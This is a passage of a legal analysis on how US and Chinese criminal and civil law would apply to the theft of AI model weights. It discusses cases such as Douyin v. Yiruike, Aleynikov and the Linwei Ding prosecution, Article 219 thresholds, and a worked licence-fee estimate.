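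The court also relied on the fact that the claimant had needed 17 months to develop its technology, while the new company supplied a working product in less than two. Because the claimant had shown similar functions, access to the secret and an implausibly short development time, the new company had to prove that it had done the work itself, and it could not. This shift in the burden of proof is a rule of civil procedure, so a criminal prosecutor would have to prove the copying. For fine-tuned models, an expert would have to compare the changes each company made to $W$ instead of the full files, because two companies that fine-tuned the same open model independently would have very similar files, with most of each number coming from $W$.

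An open licence may require companies that distribute a modified model to publish their changes. A company that failed to do so might be liable to its licensor, but its weights would still be unknown to the public. The more practical objection is that a small fine-tune may not be worth much. An afternoon's training on public examples might give $\Delta$ so little value that no prosecutor would bring the case, while months of work on scarce medical data could make it valuable enough to justify a prosecution.

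### Weights on other people's computers

A developer often has to put its weights on computers owned by someone else, such as a cloud company. This does not end their secrecy if the host has agreed to keep them confidential. Article 9 of Order 126 lists such agreements, and instructions to suppliers and customers, among the confidentiality measures that count. A business customer that runs the model on its own servers is in a similar position, so an employee of Mistral's customer who leaked the model could have taken a secret even though Mistral had given the customer the file.

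A customer that licenses the weights may have rights of its own. Section 1839(4) defines a trade secret's owner to include a licence holder, and Article 8 of Order 126 treats authorized licensees as right holders. If thieves copied the weights from a licensed hospital's server, both the hospital and the developer could therefore be victims, and investigators would want to look at the security of both.

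Trade secrets are harder to protect in products on general sale. The Shanghai guide describes, as a warning, a lawsuit that a maker of machines for testing packaging materials brought against a competitor. The company had made its customers promise to keep the technology confidential and had put a notice on each machine that opening it would void the guarantee. The contract bound only the first buyer, so a third party could acquire a machine on the open market and take it apart, and the Supreme People's Court held that the company had not done enough to protect its secret. Weights inside a phone app or a car may raise the same problem. For such products the guide recommends measures that can resist reverse engineering, which is working out how something was made by examining it. Both countries generally allow reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product. Whether sending questions to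 a model is reverse engineering is a separate issue that matters mainly for distillation.

### *Douyin v. Yiruike*

The leading Chinese decision about model parameters concerned an app of this kind. On 15 June 2020 the Chinese company that runs Douyin, TikTok's sister app, launched an effect that turned a user's face into a manga drawing while they were filming. On 4 August its competitor Yiruike added a similar effect to its camera app, B612. Given the same photographs, the two effects produced nearly identical results, while other companies' manga effects produced visibly different ones.

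Douyin hired artists to draw manga versions of more than 50,000 photographs for its effect, according to *人工智能3.0* (2026), a collection of articles by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. It trained a modified version of CycleGAN, a published image model, on the pairs of photographs and drawings, and had the artists correct flaws that the model could not fix. An expert found that the two companies' models were the same except for details that hardly affected the pictures. The expert thought it unlikely that the companies had developed them independently, and Yiruike did not produce adequate evidence that it had developed its own.

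Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, seeking 5 million yuan in damages and over 240,000 yuan in costs. A Beijing district court rejected the copyright claim but ruled for Douyin on unfair competition. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on appeal. The Supreme People's Court's summary of the case gives the amount Douyin claimed but not the damages it received.

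Both courts relied on Article 2 of the AUCL, the general clause, which requires businesses to compete honestly and in line with business ethics. Neither applied the article on trade secrets. The appeal court reasoned that the companies were direct competitors, that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained an advantage from it, and that Yiruike had harmed that advantage by offering a substitute. It also found that companies in the field recognize a duty not to use the structure and parameters of another company's trained model without permission. The court applied Article 2 on the basis that the conduct was not covered by any specialized intellectual-property law or by any of the specific acts of unfair competition in the AUCL, which include infringement of trade secrets.

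The court did not need to decide whether the parameters were a trade secret, because Douyin had not claimed they were. Zhong Lun suggests that Douyin avoided this claim because Yiruike could have raised reverse engineering as a defense, and thinks the choice was prudent. There was no evidence that Yiruike had hired away a Douyin engineer or broken into a server, so the most plausible explanation was that it had extracted the model from the app. The expert said that a technician could do this and decrypt the file.

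The ruling, known as the first Chinese case on AI model parameters, is therefore of limited help to a prosecutor. Article 219 punishes infringement of trade secrets, and no article of the Criminal Law punishes a mere breach of business ethics, so a finding under the general clause cannot replace a finding that the weights were a secret. The judgment does support a prosecutor on two smaller points, that trained parameters have commercial value and that experts can compare them. In the example case, the engineer took the weights from inside the company, so reverse engineering would not be a defence, and Article 10 of the AUCL fits the facts much better than it did in Yiruike's case.

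### A breach of the AUCL is not enough

Order 126 closely describes the conduct in the example case. Under Article 10, an employee uses improper means if he transfers a secret without authority to a cloud drive or device that the owner does not control. Article 14 covers a third party that uses a secret although it knew, or should have known, how someone had obtained it. To judge what the managers in Shenzhen should have known, officials would consider, among other things, whether the source and the price made sense, and no legitimate seller would offer a 100-million-dollar model for the price of a flat.

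The consequences, however, are civil or administrative. The developer could sue for damages, or report the company to the local market regulator, which can inspect its offices, seize property and look into its bank accounts. The regulator can order the company to stop using the weights and delete them. Order 126 sets the fine at between 100,000 and 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases. Even the maximum fine might be worth paying for a company that had saved the cost of training the model.

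A breach of the AUCL alone is not a crime, so Chinese officials would be free to refuse an American request. Article 27 of Order 126 requires regulators to transfer suspected crimes to the criminal authorities, who must then apply the Criminal Law. That law sets further conditions, such as a sufficiently serious infringement and, for a recipient, actual knowledge rather than reason to know.

The administrative route can still be useful to the developer, which can complain to the regulator directly without any request from Washington. Under Article 29 of the Order, however, the AUCL reaches infringements abroad only if they disrupt the Chinese market and harm businesses in China. That would fit the reversed variant, where an American company runs a Chinese developer's weights and competes with it in China. It would help less against the engineer in California, although the Chinese company's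 use of the file would take place in China and fall under the ordinary rules.

American law also separates private wrongs from crimes. xAI's lawsuit against its former researcher is only a company's allegation of a trade-secret violation. An American official handling a Chinese request would need to find a criminal offence, such as the one in section 1832, even if a civil court had already awarded the developer damages.

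### Copyright as a fallback

If a court held that stolen weights were not a trade secret, for instance because the owner had protected them badly, a prosecutor could try charging copyright infringement instead. Copyright does not depend on secrecy, and both countries punish some infringements as crimes. But copyright may not protect model weights.

US copyright law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to produce a result. Weights are numbers that a program multiplies, so they look more like the program's data. Copyright also requires some human creativity. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the effort of compiling a telephone directory did not earn it copyright, and the same reasoning would make the 100 million dollars spent on training irrelevant. The developer's engineers did not choose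 the individual numbers, which the training program set to reduce its errors, though the developer could argue that their choices about the architecture and training data were creative. No American court appears to have decided whether copyright protects weights.

The Chinese position is similar. The Shanghai guide limits copyright in AI to material such as sequences of coded instructions. In *Douyin v. Yiruike*, the district court said that training makes a tool for generating pictures and is not creation in the sense of copyright law. This remark settles little about copyright in weights, because Douyin had claimed copyright in the manga images, not the weights, and did not appeal on this point.

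Zhong Lun is more open to copyright protection, but mainly for a model's structure, which engineers define in code. It illustrates why the parameters are a weaker case with the function $y = ax + b$. In ordinary software a programmer would choose $a$ and $b$, whereas in machine learning a program finds them by fitting the function to many examples of $x$ and $y$. Shao reaches a more negative conclusion about European law for related reasons. Developers do not fully control how their choices shape the trained model, and its core is a mathematical function, which copyright does not protect. Copyright would also leave much of what developers care about unprotected, since a rival can build a model that behaves the same way without copying any of its text.

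Even if copyright protected weights, the criminal provisions would fit the example case badly. Under 18 U.S.C. section 2319, making or distributing copies of a work carries more than one year in prison for a first offence only if there were at least ten copies, worth at least 2,500 dollars, within 180 days, with an exception for putting certain unreleased works on a public network. The engineer made one copy and the company loaded it onto four servers, so the maximum would be one year. In the reversed variant, that maximum would fall just short of what section 3512 requires for a search warrant.

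China's copyright offence, in Article 217 of the Criminal Law, covers computer software and carries up to ten years in prison. But it requires that the offender copy and distribute the work, or make it available to the public online, for profit. The company in Shenzhen keeps the weights on its own servers and sends customers only the answers. If the engineer had also taken the program that runs the model, that program would clearly be protected by copyright in both countries, but the company would still not have distributed it.

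## US trade-secret crimes applied to stolen weights

Copyright law would punish the engineer in the example case lightly, if at all, so an American prosecutor would start with the Economic Espionage Act. Trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison if done for economic gain (section 1832) and up to fifteen if done to benefit a foreign government (section 1831). The weights are probably a trade secret, but the prosecutor would still have to prove what the defendants did, knew and intended. Section 1832 also requires a link between the secret and commerce.

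### Copying, receiving and running the file

Section 1832 lists the forbidden acts in three paragraphs. The first covers stealing or concealing a secret, or getting it by fraud. The second covers copying, downloading, uploading or sending it without authorization. The third covers receiving, buying or possessing it while knowing it was stolen. The second paragraph is meant for thefts that leave the owner with its own copy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

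The second paragraph describes the engineer's conduct well, because he had permission to work with the file but not to take a copy out of the company. He also couldn't claim that he was only taking his general skills to a new employer, a defence that often complicates these cases. An older Justice Department manual, *Theft of Commercial Trade Secrets*, notes that Congress did not want to punish people for doing that. An engineer who remembers how his team cleaned its training data might be able to argue that this knowledge is part of his skill, but he could not argue that about a file of a trillion numbers.

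The managers in Shenzhen fall under the third paragraph because they accepted the file knowing where it came from. None of the paragraphs mentions using a secret, so running the model is not a listed act. This gap would not help the managers, because they possess the file and copy it when they load it onto their servers. It might protect customers who pay for the model's answers, even if they know the company stole the model, because they receive text and not weights.

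### What the defendants knew and intended

Section 1832 requires an intent to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. This intent is easy to prove in the example, because the managers want to sell the model's answers and the engineer presumably wants money or a job. It would be harder to prove if an engineer posted the weights online because he thought powerful models should be public. The Congressional Research Service cites the Justice Department's view that someone who does not intend anyone to gain economically cannot be prosecuted under the section. A prosecutor could reply that giving companies a free model is an economic benefit, but the leaker would have a credible defense.

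The defendant must also intend to injure the owner or know that the theft will injure it. The US House committee that reported the bill in 1996 described this as being aware, to a practical certainty, that the theft would cause the owner some disadvantage. The prosecutor does not have to show that the developer lost a customer.

Courts disagree about what a defendant must know about the information taken. The Justice Department argues that the defendant need only know that it belongs to someone else who has an exclusive right to it. The trial judge in the case of Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, required proof that he knew the information was a trade secret, while a judge in Illinois required knowledge that it had the general attributes of one. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that a chemist, Xiaorong You, needed to know only that the information was proprietary. The disagreement should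 matter little for weights, because the developer's contract forbade the engineer to take the file and anyone in the industry knows that companies guard the weights of closed models.

It matters more for a recipient who claims ignorance, since the third paragraph requires knowledge that someone stole or took the secret without permission. Carelessness would not meet that standard, but American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If the managers suspected a theft and avoided asking the engineer about the file so that they could deny knowing, a jury could convict them.

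### *Aleynikov* and models kept inside the company

The commerce element exists because the US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states and with other countries but gives it no general power to punish theft. Prosecutors treated the element as a formality until they lost a case over it.

Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer at Goldman Sachs who worked on the bank's high-speed securities trading software. In 2009, shortly before leaving for a new firm, he uploaded part of the source code to a server in Germany. A jury convicted him under section 1832, which then covered secrets related to or included in a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction. The software was very valuable to Goldman because no one else had it, but the court held that it was not a product made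 for commerce, since Goldman used it internally and did not intend to sell or license it.

Congress changed the wording in December 2012. It is now enough if the secret relates to a product or service that plays a part in trade across state or national borders, or is "intended for use" in such trade. Goldman's trading system would easily meet this requirement, since the firm used it to trade across state borders.

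A chatbot available to customers in several states also meets the requirement, and so do its weights. A model used only inside the company is a harder case. Suppose staff use it to write code and design experiments for a model that customers will later buy. The internal model relates to that later product, and the words "intended for use" mean that the product doesn't have to exist yet. In *United States v. Agrawal* (2013), another case about trading software, an appeals court read even the old wording similarly broadly. It accepted that the securities a bank traded could be the product to which its secret code related.

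A prosecutor's case would be weakest if the stolen model were an experiment that the developer trained to answer a scientific question and never planned to use for anything else. Even then, the prosecutor could argue that the experiment was part of developing commercial models, since a company that spends $100 million on training usually has a commercial purpose. No court is publicly known to have decided this question for an AI model.

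### Failed thefts and joint plans

An attempt carries the same maximum penalty as a completed theft. It requires the intent to commit the offence and a substantial step towards it. If the developer's security staff cut off the engineer's transfer after 500 of the 2,000 gigabytes, the managers would have only a quarter of the model, which would not run, but the engineer would still face up to ten years in prison.

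A person can be guilty of attempting to steal a trade secret even if the target is not a real secret. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), which began with an undercover operation over the formula for a cancer drug, an appeals court held that guilt for an attempt depends on the facts as the defendant believes them to be. Investigators could therefore build an attempt case by offering a suspected buyer a file of random numbers labelled as a frontier model. Another appeals court has doubted whether the rule covers someone who tries to sell information the public already has. That doubt could help a thief who steals a "private" model that turns out to be identical to a published one.

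To prove conspiracy, the prosecutor must show an agreement to commit the theft and at least one act by any member to carry it out. If the managers and the engineer agreed on the plan before he copied the file, his copying would make all of them liable for conspiracy. If he took the file on his own and sold it to the managers later, they would be liable for receiving it, but for conspiracy only if they then agreed on something further, such as sending a second copy.

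### Theft for a foreign government

Section 1831 covers the same acts as section 1832 and treats attempt and conspiracy the same way. It differs in who benefits from the offense, what the prosecutor does not have to prove, and the penalties.

| | Section 1832 | Section 1831 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
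| Defendant's state of mind | Intends the benefit, and intends or knows of injury to the owner | Intends or knows of the benefit |
| Link to commerce | Required | Not required |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum standard fine, individual | 250,000 dollars | 5 million dollars |
| Maximum standard fine, organization | 5 million dollars or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | 10 million dollars or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

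The fine on an organization for stealing weights could be very large, because the statute counts the research costs the organization avoided as part of the secret's value to it. If a court put that value at the 100 million dollars spent on training, the company in Shenzhen would face a maximum fine of 300 million. The court can also order restitution to the developer and confiscate property used in the crime, but it might not be able to collect any of this from a company with no assets in the United States.

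Section 1831 is difficult to use when the theft benefits a Chinese company rather than the Chinese government, because a company counts as a "foreign instrumentality" only if the government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. State ownership can satisfy this test. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) describes the case of Walter Liew, a California businessman who sold DuPont's trade secrets to Chinese state-owned companies. An appeals court upheld the convictions of Liew and his company.

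The government may not be able to finish a case against a defendant abroad, even when the buyer is state-owned. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, and three subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the department cannot bring the charges again.

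To use section 1831 against the private company in the example, a prosecutor would need evidence of state control, or evidence that the defendants meant to help the government or knew that they would. A state fund's small shareholding in the company would probably not be enough by itself. Prosecutors also need approval from senior Justice Department officials to bring a charge under section 1831, but not under section 1832.

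### Acts outside the United States

Under section 1837, both offences can cover conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organization formed under American law, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States.

The engineer copied the file in California, so his own prosecution does not depend on section 1837. His copying is also the most obvious act linking the managers to the United States. The link is strong if they planned the theft with him. If they became involved only afterwards, they could argue that his offence was already complete and that no act in the United States furthered their own offence of receiving the file in Shenzhen. The prosecutor's best answers would be the sending of the file from California and any sales to American customers. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a civil case about stolen radio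 technology, an appeals court held that the domestic act does not have to be a complete theft. A federal trial court in Washington State has also held that the defendant need not be the person who commits that act.

In the intrusion variant, a hacker in China commands the developer's computers in the United States to copy and send the file. A court would very probably treat that as an act in the United States. The law's reach weakens as copies are resold. If the company in Shenzhen sold a copy to a firm in a third country that had no dealings with Americans, the theft in California would be a distant link to the United States, and Congress meant to require a genuine one.

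Section 1837 should not be an obstacle in the reversed variant, because section 3512 has the American judge treat the copying as if it had happened in the United States. The copying would then be punishable by up to ten years in prison under section 1832, far above the minimum needed for a search warrant.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The nearest precedent is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, who stole Google trade secrets but not model weights. According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage and Theft of*, the secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival would have had to build something from these documents, but could run a model from stolen weights immediately.

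Ding joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said more than 2,000 pages contained trade secrets.

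During those months a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. According to Mint, he told Google about neither, and prosecutors said he had an intern use his ID card to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files from the cloud to his own computer.

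The government charged him in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* cites all three paragraphs that list prohibited acts in each section, so it covers possessing the secrets as well as copying them. It has one count under each section for each of seven categories of secrets. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* reports that an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

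Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts on 29 June. He found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). That intent was enough for section 1832. On 20 August he acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his acts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

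The problem was that the uploads ended in April 2023, while the clearest evidence of a plan to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. At a hearing in June, Judge Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's earlier intent from the later plans. Prosecutors answered that Ding had hoped to work with the Chinese government as early as May 2022, and that the download in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial.

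If an engineer copied a file of model weights in March to start a business and offered it to a Chinese ministry in October, the copying would support only a charge under section 1832. The offer, or the engineer's possession of the file in October, might support a charge under section 1831, but the prosecutor would have to charge that later conduct separately and explain it to the jury.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Mint. He also fined Ding $25,000 and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. A weights thief might well get a longer sentence, because the federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses and allow a judge to count the cost of developing stolen information. A short sentence does not weaken section 1832 as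 a basis for legal assistance, because rules such as the one in section 3512 depend on the maximum sentence, which is still ten years.

The Justice Department is challenging the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Neither appeal had a publicly reported decision by early December 2026. The government can appeal the acquittal because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding. That seems too pessimistic about the government's chances, because the appeals court does not have to defer to Chhabria and must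 read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

Outside the courts, the State Department imposed sanctions on 19 October on Zhisuan, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023. It had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). MiraclePlus denied that it had invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

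Sanctions require no jury, no suspect in custody and no match between the two countries' laws, but unlike a successful request for legal assistance, they produce no evidence. China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition" the next day and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The ministry does not decide requests for legal assistance, but its statement suggests how Beijing reacts to an accusation linking its AI industry to theft.

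### The better charge for a request to China

Ding's case shows that theft under section 1832 can be much easier to prove than espionage. The same uploads supported seven convictions for theft but, in the judge's view, none for espionage. An American prosecutor who needs evidence from China has a further reason to prefer section 1832.

In the summary of facts for a request under section 1832, the US would state that an engineer copied a company's secret and that another company knowingly took it for profit. Chinese officials can compare this with Article 219 without conceding anything about their own government. They don't need to find a Chinese counterpart for the commerce element, which exists because of the limits on Congress's power. Under section 1831, the US would have to state that the theft was meant to benefit China, or that the defendants knew it would. Chinese officials would then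 be helping to prove an accusation against their own state, and they could refuse on political or security grounds even if the offences matched. The request might even go to the Ministry of State Security, for which Xu Yanjun worked.

If the recipient were a military laboratory, Chinese officials would recognize a state operation even if the request for evidence cited section 1832. They could offer evidence on the condition that prosecutors not use it for an espionage charge, and an American prosecutor might accept that condition in a case against a private company. Where evidence of a state link is strong, section 1831 may still be the right charge in an American court, but the prosecutor would have to expect to prove it without help from Beijing.

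### Other federal charges

If the thief hacked into a computer system to take the weights, a prosecutor would probably add a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Several other statutes might also apply, but they are harder to match with Chinese law.

Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. section 1343) carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications across state or national borders. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), which concerned a newspaper reporter who leaked his column's contents to traders, the Supreme Court held that a company's confidential information can be property for this purpose. It also treated the reporter's pretence of loyalty as part of the fraud, and the engineer who hides his plan while he copies the file is in a similar position. China's ordinary fraud offence (Article 266 of its Criminal Law)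 is narrower. Chinese courts generally require that the victim hand over property because of a mistaken belief, and the developer handed nothing over. The request could still succeed if the same facts amounted to trade-secret theft in China, but the fraud charge would add little to it.

The National Stolen Property Act punishes people who move stolen goods worth at least 5,000 dollars across state or national borders, or who knowingly receive them. Aleynikov's jury also convicted him under this Act, and the appeals court reversed that conviction too, because source code in purely electronic form is not "goods", even if it is later saved on a physical device. Samarth Agrawal, by contrast, had printed his employer's code on paper and carried it home, and the court upheld his conviction. If the engineer uploaded the weights, the Act would not apply. If he walked out with a drive that belonged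 to the developer and already held the file, it might. China also punishes the theft of a drive, though an official might value it as hardware and not as a 100-million-dollar model.

An export-control charge depends on the rules in force on the day the file leaves the country. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A prosecutor would therefore need a later control on weights or a broader control. For example, the government requires a licence to send almost any controlled technology to companies on its Entity List, so the charge could be simple if the company in Shenzhen were on it. A wilful violation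 is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Such a charge would be a poor basis for a request to Beijing. The American offence is defying Washington's decision about what Chinese companies may have. China opposes many of those decisions, and its officials would have little reason to help enforce one against a Chinese company, even if sending the same file out of China without a licence would be a crime under China's own export controls.

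## Chinese trade-secret crimes applied to stolen weights

If China received an American request based on section 1832, its officials would compare the facts with Article 219 of China's Criminal Law. The article's current wording comes from Amendment XI, in force since 1 March 2021. Article 219 covers nearly everything that section 1832 does, and some conduct that section 1832 does not. But it applies only to infringements above a threshold of seriousness, which courts usually measure in money, so someone has to estimate the value of the stolen weights.

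### The acts that Article 219 lists

The article covers obtaining a trade secret by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion, "electronic intrusion" or other improper means, as well as disclosing a secret obtained that way, using it or letting others use it. It also covers people who obtained a secret properly but breach a duty of confidence by disclosing it, using it or letting others use it. Anyone who knows of such an infringement and still obtains, discloses or uses the secret, or lets others use it, commits the same offence.

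China's highest court and highest prosecution office explained two of these terms in their 2025 Interpretation, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court and Supreme People’s Procuratorate Issue Interpretation* (2025). Illegal copying counts as theft even if the owner keeps the original. Getting a secret by using a computer system without permission counts as electronic intrusion. In the intrusion variant, the outsider who copies the weights over the internet therefore falls under Article 219, and possibly also Article 285 on computer crimes.

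The engineer is harder to classify, because his job gave him access to the file. If copying it out of the company is theft, he is guilty as soon as he has the copy. If it is only a breach of confidence, he is not guilty until he discloses or uses the file, which would matter if police stopped him at the airport with the drive. To argue that he is not a thief, a defence lawyer could quote the official comments in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate Release Typical Cases* (2025), which describe a thief of secrets as someone who did not lawfully know or hold them beforehand.

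In one case in the Shanghai guide, however, the court seems to have treated copying as theft even though the defendant was entitled to be on the system. Guo, a founder and the chief operating officer of an AI chip company, used his administrator account to copy the company's core code to an extra computer in the server room and upload it to the cloud. Staff noticed the computer in November 2022, and in April 2024 a Shanghai court convicted him of infringing trade secrets and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The inference that the court saw this as theft rests on the reported measure of the loss, a licence fee, which the rules use for secrets taken by improper means.

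Article 219 also lists using a secret, which section 1832 does not, so running the stolen model is itself an offence in China. It is also broader on motive, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted intentionally but not that he meant to benefit anyone or harm the owner. An engineer who posted weights online because he thought powerful models should be public would have a credible defence in the United States but a poor one in China. If he had taken them from a Chinese developer, American officials might have to tell Beijing that the two countries' trade-secret offences did not match.

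Article 219 does not cover extracting a secret from a product bought on the market. *China's SPP Releases 2025 Typical Cases of Criminal Intellectual Property Protection* (China IP Law Update, 2026) describes a company that bought a competitor's solar inverters, cracked the chips inside and copied their programs into its own products. Prosecutors in Ningbo concluded that this was reverse engineering and not a trade-secret crime. They charged copyright infringement instead, and the court sentenced four people to prison terms ranging from two years to three years and three months. Someone who extracted weights from a phone app could also argue that this was reverse engineering. A copyright charge would then depend on whether copyright protects weights, which is doubtful.

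### Managers who accept the file

Until 2021, Article 219 also covered recipients who should have known that a secret was stolen. The amendment deleted those words, so a prosecutor now has to show that the managers in Shenzhen knew. This matches the American requirement and is stricter than the AUCL's civil standard.

The Shanghai guide describes a similar sale between two former colleagues. Yang, the head of research at a company that made location trackers, left in 2016 and took the source code with him. Xu, who had already left to found his own company, paid for the code and used it in two products that he sold to their old employer's customers. A court in Shenzhen found that Xu knew whose code it was. It convicted both men and sentenced each to two years and ten months in prison and a fine of 500,000 yuan.

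In another case from the guide, a court also convicted the head of a car-parts company, who used designs for a sunroof although he knew that a new employee might be disclosing a former employer's secrets. The court ruled in January 2020, under the law's older wording, so a lawyer today could argue that suspecting a theft no longer counts as knowing of one. That argument would not help the managers in the example case, because they know where the file came from.

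The company itself can also be guilty under Article 220, in which case the court fines it and punishes the managers responsible. The 2025 Interpretation sets fines at roughly one to ten times the illegal income, so a company that had earned 3 million yuan from the model might pay up to 30 million yuan, far less than the 300 million dollars possible under the Economic Espionage Act. The Interpretation also treats people who knowingly supply server hosting, storage or money as accomplices. A cloud provider that knew it was hosting stolen weights would therefore risk prosecution, but one that did not know what its customer was running would not.

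### The threshold of seriousness

Article 219 punishes infringements only in "serious circumstances". Before the amendment, prosecutors had to prove major losses to the owner. Now they can rely on the offender's gain or other serious facts instead.

Under Article 17 of the 2025 Interpretation, circumstances are serious if the owner lost, or the offender illegally gained, at least 300,000 yuan. The Supreme People's Court's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025) converts this to 41,000 dollars. The threshold falls to 100,000 yuan for someone who has received a criminal or administrative penalty for a trade-secret violation within the previous two years. The maximum prison term for serious circumstances is three years.

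At ten times these amounts, the circumstances count as "particularly serious" and the sentence rises to between three and ten years. For a first offender, the threshold is 3 million yuan, about 410,000 dollars. An infringement that directly drives the owner into bankruptcy or closure also qualifies, whatever the amount. Before 2025, the threshold was 2.5 million yuan.

Section 1832 has no minimum amount, so an employee who takes a customer list worth 10,000 dollars can be guilty of a federal crime in the United States but not of a crime under Article 219. China could then refuse to help with the case. Frontier weights are worth far more, but the American request should still include an estimate of the loss, backed by evidence. Otherwise a reluctant official could reply that the facts do not show a crime under Chinese law.

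### Loss when nobody has used the secret

Chinese prosecutors used to have trouble with cases in which a thief had only copied a file, because the offence required major losses and the owner had not yet lost any customers. Article 18 of the 2025 Interpretation, which mostly repeats rules from 2020, bases the measure of loss on what the offender did.

| What the offender did | How the court may measure the loss |
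|---|---|
| Took the secret by improper means and went no further | A reasonable licence fee |
| Took it by improper means, then disclosed or used it | The owner's lost profits, or the licence fee if that is higher |
| Held it properly, then disclosed or used it in breach of a duty | The owner's lost profits |
| Obtained or used it knowing of someone else's infringement | The owner's lost profits |
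| Made it public or destroyed it | Its commercial value, including development costs and expected income |

A licence fee is what someone would pay for permission to use the secret. The fee counts even when the thief never used the secret because, according to the court's English summary, theft and other improper means pose a greater risk than other infringements.

In one of the Typical Cases of 2025, Wang, an engineer at a car company in Wuhu, was about to join an electric-car maker. In April 2021 he removed the hard disks from two team leaders' computers and uploaded the designs for a console switch and a one-button starter to his own cloud account. There was no evidence that he had used them. An assessor put a reasonable licence fee at 1.14 million yuan, and the court convicted him on that basis. Under the Interpretation, an offender who has not disclosed or used a secret may receive a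 lighter sentence, but he is still guilty if the licence fee is high enough.

The owner can add to its loss what it spent to limit the damage or secure its computer systems again. After a theft of weights, forensic investigators, new credentials and rebuilt access controls would very probably cost a frontier developer more than 41,000 dollars, and could easily cost more than 410,000. These costs may be the easiest loss to prove, because the developer has the invoices.

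### The sum for the example case

Suppose that police arrest the engineer before he has given the weights to anyone. An assessor has to estimate what a company would have paid to run the model. No public market sets a price for the weights of a closed frontier model, so the assessor would probably work from expected income:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{r\,S_t}{(1+d)^t}$$

Here $F$ is the licence fee, $S_t$ is the licensee's sales from the model in year $t$, $r$ is the share of sales it pays to the owner, $n$ is the number of years before the model is out of date, and $d$ is the rate at which the assessor discounts later income.

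In an invented example, the licensee sells $20 million of answers a year and pays the owner 10 percent, or $2 million. Newer models replace this one after two years, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The fee is then 2/1.1 + 2/1.21 million dollars, or about $3.5 million (25 million yuan). This is more than eight times the threshold for particularly serious circumstances, so the engineer would face three to ten years in prison.

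The result is not very sensitive to the assumptions. With the other figures unchanged, the fee would fall below 3 million yuan only if the licensee's sales were below about 2.4 million dollars a year, and below the threshold for any crime only if they were below 240,000 dollars. A company that could sell so little would be unlikely to steal a frontier model.

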